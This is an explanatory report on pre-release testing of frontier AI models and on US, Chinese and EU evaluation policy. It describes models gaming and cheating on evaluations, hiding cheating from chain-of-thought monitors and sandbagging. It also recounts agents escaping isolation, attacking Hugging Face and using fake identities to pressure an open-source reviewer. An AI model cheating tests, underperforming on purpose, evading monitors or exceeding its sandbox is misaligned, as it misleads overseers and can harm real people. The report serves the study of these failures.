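A small token budget can make a capable model fail a test, but test results can also overstate a model's ability if it cheats. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model cheated so often that METR could not get a usable estimate of its time horizon.

### METR's evaluation and its terms

OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, whose name suggests weaker safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its coding harness, answered questions about the model and described incidents from internal use.

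METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, as is usual for the company's private assessors. METR did not change any conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. It sometimes cheated by trying to find out the expected answer or how the task would be graded.

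METR normally counts cheating as failure. It also calculated the 50% time horizon in two other ways:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The lowest of the three figures would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. METR considered none of them a robust measurement.

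METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR therefore had to rely partly on the developer's results, which an outside evaluation is supposed to check. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, according to Forkast.

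### How one scoring choice moves the estimate

An invented example shows how the same attempts can produce such different horizons. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks without cheating. It also makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves eight honestly, fails five honestly and cheats on seven. With only two lengths of task, METR's curve passes exactly through both success rates:

| Treatment of the seven cheating attempts | Success on 16-hour tasks | Estimated 50% time horizon |
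|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 8 of 20 (40%) | 10 hours |
| Dropped | 8 of 13 (62%) | 34 hours |
| Counted as successes | 15 of 20 (75%) | 256 hours |

If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate falls below 50% at a task length somewhere between one hour and 16 hours, so the evaluator has results from tasks both shorter and longer than that point. With the other two ways of treating cheating, the model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks, so the evaluator has to extrapolate to longer ones, as METR did with Claude Mythos Preview.

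The problem is worse because the curve plots task length in doublings. When cheating counts as success, the curve falls so gently that it doesn't reach 50% until four doublings past 16 hours, which multiplies the horizon by 16.

Counting the seven attempts as failures assumes the model could not have succeeded honestly in any of them, and counting them as successes assumes it could have succeeded in all of them. Dropping them assumes it would have done as well on them as on the other 13, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. If the evaluator has caught all the cheating, the honest success rate is between 40% and 75%, but the attempts don't show where in that range.

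An evaluator could close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and run the tasks again. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. But scores from the revised tasks would be harder to compare with older models' scores, and a pre-release review leaves little time to fix tasks.

### AISI's study of five models

In July 2026, AISI reported how often five models had tried to cheat on its cybersecurity challenges. Each model made 475 attempts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

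| Model | Attempts with detected cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the attempts were independent, each rate has a margin of error of two to three percentage points. The order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably is not.

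More capable models did not consistently cheat more. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attributes much of the variation to how developers trained the models. NIST explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, can teach it to exploit loopholes if the training tasks contain them.

AISI used another language model as a monitor to find the cheating. The monitor read the full record of each attempt and labelled both the attempt and the individual actions in it. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked how many cases it missed among examples that people had already identified. Because the monitor can miss cases, the reported rates are lower bounds. They include every detected attempt to cheat, whether or not it succeeded. AISI's staff separately review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results.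 As far as AISI knows, no successful cheating has inflated those results.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides some independent support for using an AI monitor. It gave agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy. It then compared an AI judge, additional hidden tests of the agent's code and a check for altered test files, using human review as the standard. The judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and the hidden tests added very little. Borderline cases are harder because people may disagree about whether an action was within the rules.

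Asking the models about their behaviour was much less reliable. In AISI's study, they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often mentioned the action but described it as allowed.

The models' reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought showed no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of cheating cases. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cases, because it decides at each step how much reasoning to write, if any. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would break the rules, then took it anyway.

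### Why other tests give different rates

The security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for newer models in December 2026. Its test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks rather than hacking challenges, and the company keeps the test items private. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, such as by deleting a file another team still needs.

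| Model | Runs with cheating, averaged over scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. Opus 5.5's confidence interval, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record. The company says it pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

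OpenAI's models had the highest cheating rates in AISI's study and the lowest in Gray Swan's. The studies used different models, tasks and definitions, so this difference does not show that OpenAI reduced cheating between July and December. In a third test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, rates for 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

A model's cheating rate can change with the conditions of the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Agents were then given a new problem with no record of earlier work. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again,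 compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Evaluators who let agents share their work may therefore measure the spread of one agent's shortcut more than each model's own tendency to cheat.

A low rate of cheating is also reassuring only if the evaluator can detect most of it. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. But METR warned that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour in future models could mean they had learned to hide it.

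### Sandbagging: when a model hides what it can do

Unlike cheating, sandbagging lowers a model's capability score, so a developer might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The most thorough test of whether evaluators could detect sandbagging is a game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), by researchers from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic.

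One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which made it possible to prove that they still had the hidden ability. The other three were harmless. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. To mislead the second team, the first could give any of the models odd habits, such as using double negatives.

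The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three harmless models of sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still got only two of the five right, no better than accusing every model.

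Removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it. Training a sandbagging model on one correct demonstration of the test task restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so evaluators could not conclude from a higher score that a model had been sandbagging. They may not need to know that if they only want to find out what the model can do.

The training worked only if the demonstration came from the test on which the model was sandbagging. An evaluator would therefore need a correct solution from that test, which may be hard to get for the most difficult tasks, and permission to fine-tune the model. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models trained with a password may be easier to restore than a model that chose to underperform. They studied only multiple-choice and similar tests with clear answers, and both sandbagging models were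 built from Llama 3.3 70B.

*Propensities Please (2026)* proposes testing whether a model is willing to sandbag. In its main scenario, the model reads that it has answered ten questions correctly and that developers will remove some of its abilities if it answers any more. The researchers compare its answers when it believes the warning with its answers when it doesn't. A drop in performance when it believes the warning would show that the model is willing to sandbag, but not whether it had done so on any other test. The scenario's instructions also tell the model to underperform covertly, so the result would not show how often models develop that aim without being told.

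### Evaluation awareness can push a result either way

A model that recognises a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it infers that its actions have no real consequences. It could also sandbag or cheat. Recognising a test may therefore cause the other problems, but a model can also do so and behave normally.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. Its 746 records of conversations and agent work included 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed natural or planned. The record's score, from 0 to 1, was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

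The researchers then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of three major developers scored higher than its predecessors.

These figures depend partly on the method. The best questions for one model could be almost useless for another, and differences in which model had written the real-use records explained 11% of the variation in scores. The models were asked directly whether they were looking at a test, and the experiment did not measure how often they consider this unprompted or whether they act on it.

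What a model writes is only a rough guide to whether it has recognised a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less often. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for recognition that it doesn't put in writing. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)*, a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

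Researchers can test whether recognition changes behaviour by altering those activations, a technique called steering. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it was in an evaluation. The model then used more type hints in tests than in simulated deployment. When the researchers suppressed the activations linked to being tested, it behaved in tests as it did in deployment. They had identified those activations before teaching the model this habit, so an evaluator might be able to use the method without knowing in advance how a model behaves differently in tests.

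Type hints are harmless, and the researchers created the difference themselves. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes a more worrying result from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. Its ordinary test results may have made it look safer than it was, although suppressing features can also disrupt a model in other ways.

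Awareness of being tested can instead make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models (2025)*, which also used steering, notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks the situation isn't real. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for this awareness by assuming that a model will always behave worse in real use.

### What a new held-out test can fix

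Of these problems, a new held-out test helps most with cheating, but only with some kinds. It prevents a model from finding a published solution online, as one leading model did on hundreds of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but not from attacking the software that runs or grades the test. New tasks can also contain new faults. AISI accidentally made a task impossible in one of its evaluations, and the model tried so persistently to get into AISI's testing systems that it triggered a security alert.

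| Problem | Effect on the result | What a new held-out test does | What else can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Raises a capability score if the evaluator counts it as success | Removes answers that are already public | Reading transcripts, AI monitors, secure test software |
| Sandbagging | Lowers a capability score | Little, if the model recognises the kind of ability being tested | Fine-tuning on correct solutions |
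| Evaluation awareness | Can change behaviour in either direction | Prevents recognition from memory, but leaves other clues | Realistic tasks, access to internal activations |

A model can sandbag on a question it has never seen, as long as it notices that the question concerns, for example, computer hacking. The benefit of new questions is also less certain for evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues made new records of models taking the tests, but many of the underlying benchmarks were public, so the models may have recognized some of them from memory. They could not do that with a new test, but it could still look artificial enough for them to recognize it as a test.

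### Realistic tests and isolated ones

A more realistic test gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested and shows what an attacker could do with the same tools. The danger is that the model's actions may affect real people, as happened at AISI in July 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted challenges on two simulated networks. AISI had left internet access on, so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

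In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but in several cases only a person's caution had prevented it.

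Problems with the task partly explain this behaviour. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. But similar behaviour occurred in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

The figures imply that Mythos 5 acted outside the rules in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would do so elsewhere. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found, so the runs were not independent. AISI also could not tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

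Isolation can fail. That same month, OpenAI agents escaped from an offline environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were looking for ways to get past the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

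AISI has tightened its network controls and monitoring, and it now requires staff to justify giving a test internet access. It is also adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Developers have gone further. Anthropic announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment.

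These restrictions make the results less informative about an attacker with internet access. A model may fail an offline test because it cannot download a tool, and the missing connection may also suggest to the model that the situation is artificial. Controls that allow approved downloads but block messages to strangers would avoid part of the problem.

Developers can also make tests of behaviour more realistic by using records of real work. Transformer reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol by having it respond in past conversations in place of an earlier model. On coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, about once in 400 tasks, the new model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. This test gives a better idea of the model's behaviour in ordinary use than a hacking challenge does, but it does not measure the most harm someone could deliberately do with the model.

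## The United States: voluntary review against classified tests

US federal agencies test AI models before release by agreement with the companies that make them. NIST's testing centre has had such agreements since 2024. In June 2026 an executive order created a second review, which uses classified tests of hacking ability. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and electronic spying, has the leading role in it. Officials cannot block a release under either arrangement. But the administration has restricted or delayed models by other means, and critics argue that the reviews are voluntary in name only.

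### CAISI's agreements with developers

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and would work with the British institute to give them feedback. Within four months, the two institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

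In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce turned the institute into CAISI and kept it within NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). CAISI's duties included testing models and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

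On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's policies, though NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not explain what changed. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

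SecureWorld concluded that every major US frontier developer was now taking part in pre-release reviews. This is true only if Meta is not counted as a major developer, since it is not one of the five companies taking part.

The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, so the centre's work is not limited to superhuman systems. Some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. The centre's role is much the same as before. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such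 as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons.

The centre is small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job because of his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre has no permanent basis in law, though a bill to give it one passed a House committee in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

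### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could hack. The White House published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Much of it concerns defending government computer systems. Section 3, on testing, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers.

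The order defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose hacking ability reaches a threshold set by the head of the NSA. Before setting it, the NSA's head must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. The Commerce Department, which has the agreements with developers, is not on that list, although officials must consult it on the design of the overall process.

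Suppose a developer has a new model in January 2027 and plans to give it to a few trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids, on 1 March. Under the order, the review could go like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether the model is covered. It is free not to ask.
2. Officials run the classified tests, and the NSA decides that the model is above the threshold. They share their assessment with the developer "as appropriate", so the developer may never learn which tasks the model solved.
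3. From 30 January, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect its secrets.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, and the partners receive the model on 1 March.
5. The developer decides when to release the model to the public.

At any of these steps, officials can warn the developer, suggest stronger safeguards or ask it to wait. If the developer refuses, the order gives them no power to stop the release. A model that reaches the NSA's threshold qualifies for a longer government review, but the developer does not need a particular result to release it.

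The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave access for three days would still comply with the order. A full 30 days would be longer than any outside evaluator got with GPT-5. But the order sets no time limit for the second step, so the whole review could take longer than a month. It also requires no new test if the developer keeps training the model after the NSA assesses it. AISI's experience with the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview suggests this could matter a great deal.

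Under its own terms, section 3 may not be read as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not rely on it to sue if officials kept a model for 40 days.

| | CAISI's agreements | Framework under the order |
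|---|---|---|
| Leading body | NIST's testing centre | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA |
| Dangers covered | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, among others | Hacking |
| Tests | Mainly unclassified | Classified |
| Length of access | Not announced | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

### Two releases in June 2026

The government soon showed that it could affect a release without a licensing rule. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The controls also led to the models' removal from public access altogether, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration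 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model openly but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after introducing it.

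The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to licensing and that OpenAI agreed to the request because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical risk firm Stratfor, also describes OpenAI as acting under pressure, and warns that such limits could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals.

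The timing makes the think tank's explanation plausible but does not prove it. OpenAI described the limited launch as part of its ongoing work with the government, and a company with federal contracts has other reasons to agree to such a request. The Anthropic case is clearer because the government used a legal power. Despite what the think tank suggests, this may not break the order's promise on licensing, since export controls do not depend on section 3. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its better argument is that officials acted without published criteria, and that nobody outside the executive branch had a clear way to review the decision.

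Both cases came before the framework was ready, so they are weak evidence of how it works. They do show that an advisory review can work like a mandatory one if the developer believes that ignoring the advice will have serious consequences.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework. It had met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The testing metrics also remained secret (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials planned to discuss the framework with companies on 4 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

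Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part. This goes further than the order, which provides for access to covered models, although the NSA has to see a model before it can decide whether it is covered. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the NSA's role in the programme as key.

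The secrecy led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. Hale (2026) reported the suit on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, along with criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy and allegations that the framework could hide manipulation of AI and corruption. The allegations concern what secrecy would permit and are not evidence that manipulation or corruption has happened. A week later, CBS News found that the White House had still not published the document.

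The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two judgements are not independent, but these gaps exist whether or not the system amounts to licensing.

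By November there were doubts about the testing centre too. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cited two unnamed former officials who said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. In September Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

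The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. The claim about publishing is no longer quite accurate. The centre's list of publications at NIST includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from mid-August, guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do, open for comment until 22 February 2027. The list has much less on American models. The only pre-release test on it is a joint one with the British institute from 2024, although the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Outsiders can therefore judge some of the centre's methods, but not most of the results that matter for American releases.

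### Why AISI had to wait

Conner's question about foreign governments came from a dispute. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Kelly, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended the request to Politico, saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

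The official's account is hard to reconcile with the two institutes' joint test of o1 in 2024, unless the policy was much more recent. The institutes also tested Kimi K3 together as late as July, but that model was Chinese.

The administration's best argument is that an unreleased model can reveal weaknesses in American systems, so the US government should learn of them first and decide who else may know. The order is at least compatible with this argument, since it gives the government access before "other trusted partners", but it does not mention foreign testers or give officials the power to exclude them.

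By the time of the report, both companies had released their models, so AISI could presumably use them as any customer could. It stood to lose early access and the versions without safeguards. The administration dropped the request in October but has not published a rule that would prevent another one.

### Secret tests and voluntary terms

Classified tests have an advantage over public ones because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, and attackers cannot use the tests as a guide. If officials run the model on government computers, the questions also never reach the developer's servers, which solves a problem that Epoch AI and AISI have when testing closed models. The tests can also include software flaws that the government knows about but the public does not.

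If officials tell the developer only whether a model is covered, each answer reveals at most one bit of information about the tests, much less than an exact score would. A developer could still submit several checkpoints to find out roughly where the threshold lies, and might want to because a model just below it would avoid a month of extra scrutiny. Like other held-out tests, classified tests do not prevent sandbagging or saturation.

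Supporters of voluntary terms can point to how much developers already share with CAISI, including models with reduced safeguards, which an unwilling company might resist handing over even under a legal duty. OpenAI credits its work with CAISI and AISI with security improvements, including joint attempts to defeat its safeguards against biological misuse. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* gives a similar reason for signing with both institutes in May. Companies have an interest in praising a system they can leave, but at least one concrete example supports their claims. SecureWorld reports that CAISI's tests found users could get past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters. Anthropic fixed both faults. This shows that voluntary tests can improve a product, but not that companies would cooperate less if testing were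 compulsory.

The main criticism of the order is that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. Mingyan Liu makes this argument in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and adds that nobody outside the agency has the position and expertise to catch mistakes. The clause that gives the decision to the NSA could refer to the threshold, to individual models or to both, and Liu takes it to mean both. The NSA must consult other agencies, but they may not have checked the tests themselves.

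Mistakes are likely, judging by how long the errors in FrontierMath's hidden problems went unnoticed. A hacking challenge that is accidentally impossible would lower every model's score, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. A task with a loophole could inflate a harmless model's score and subject it to a month's review.

Another objection is that the threshold is based only on hacking ability. A new model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but was no better at hacking than its predecessor, would not be a covered model. CAISI could test it under its own agreements, but the order would not provide for 30 days of access or a period of use by trusted partners. The order's defenders could answer that it was meant to deal with cybersecurity and that the NSA is the wrong agency to judge biology. This is a good reason not to give the NSA more subjects, but the order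 would still not cover such a model. The threshold also leaves out the risk of losing control of a model, although the incidents of July and August partly involved that risk.

The critics' strongest objection is to the secrecy of the rules, because the reasons for hiding test questions do not apply to them. The government could publish who may request a review, how long each step takes, how a developer can object and what makes an organisation a trusted partner without helping any model pass a test. Publishing the exact threshold would be riskier, since developers could aim just below it. The Center for American Progress points out that, without any public criteria, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have no obvious way to find out.

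### Research centres as outside assessors

Liu proposes that the Defense Department choose third-party assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres, which are privately run organisations that do research for the government under long-term contracts. Liu's candidates are centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud-computing services that an outside assessor has examined. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

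These centres have cybersecurity experience, secure buildings and staff who can work with classified material. Their contracts restrict outside work, so unlike many private evaluators, they do not depend on money from AI developers. Liu acknowledges that another assessor would require more time and money, but considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist.

The proposal would make the tests more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays them for other work. Liu considers the centres' existing relationships with the agencies an advantage, but a centre that relies on the department for income may hesitate to tell the NSA that its tests are faulty. The public would not see the results, and the threshold would still cover only hacking.

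If the assessors repeated the NSA's tests on every model after the NSA had finished, the two teams would have to share the 30 days, leaving about two weeks each. AISI's most thorough tests take longer than that. The centres would be more useful checking the tests before any model takes them. Their experts could attempt each task without seeing the solution, look for loopholes and confirm that the scoring works. They could do this between reviews, without delaying a release, and it would address Liu's worry about undetected errors. They might then repeat only the tests with results close to the threshold, where a few faulty tasks could change the decision.

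An assessor outside the Defense Department would be more independent of the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre under the Commerce Department, which could also work on dangers other than hacking. But the government would have to build it, whereas Liu's candidates could start sooner. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses a different conflict of interest, in which developers choose the companies that assess them. It proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. This body would help with private reviews such as METR's, but would not by itself give anyone access to the NSA's tests.

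## China, the European Union and California: legal duties to test before release

Developers can decline the federal reviews in the United States, but China, the European Union and California require testing or disclosure by law. China's regulator tests public AI services and can keep them offline. The EU requires developers to evaluate their most capable models and report the results, and California requires large developers to publish how they assess risks. Developers don't need approval from the EU or California before releasing a model.

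### China's filing procedure

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI, of July 2023, requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the state. In practice, this covers most chatbots and image generators open to the public. The wording closely follows an older rule for recommendation algorithms, under which companies filed within ten working days after launch.

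The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, made the procedure for generative AI much stricter than the wording suggests. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, describes how it worked in 2024, drawing on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it:

1. The company makes the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality.
2. For a public product, it also submits a report on its own safety assessment, a list of blocked keywords and its set of test questions.
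3. It gives the provincial authorities accounts on the unreleased service. Officials test the model, or possibly pay outside agencies to do so.
4. If the officials are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
5. The regulator accepts the filing and publishes it, and the company can open the service.

Scholars disagree about whether this registration procedure amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan. They indicate that officials get access before launch and can block a service. No company formally fails, but some may go through many rounds of changes. The procedure is therefore a release gate, although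 the lawyers' accounts conflicted on some details, including whether provincial officials ran tests themselves or only forwarded documents.

The regulator had accepted 190 models by August 2024. It accepted 48 new services in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services* (2026) reports another 120 in May and June, bringing the total to 988. Those 120 average about two a day nationwide, so reviewers are unlikely to give each service weeks of expert probing. Because the government publishes only successful filings, outsiders cannot calculate how often first attempts fail.

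### What the Chinese standard measures

The Standardization Administration of China's current national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It supports the filing process and describes the tests in detail.

| Material the developer prepares | Minimum size | Minimum updating | Random sample for the test | Result needed |
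|---|---|---|---|---|
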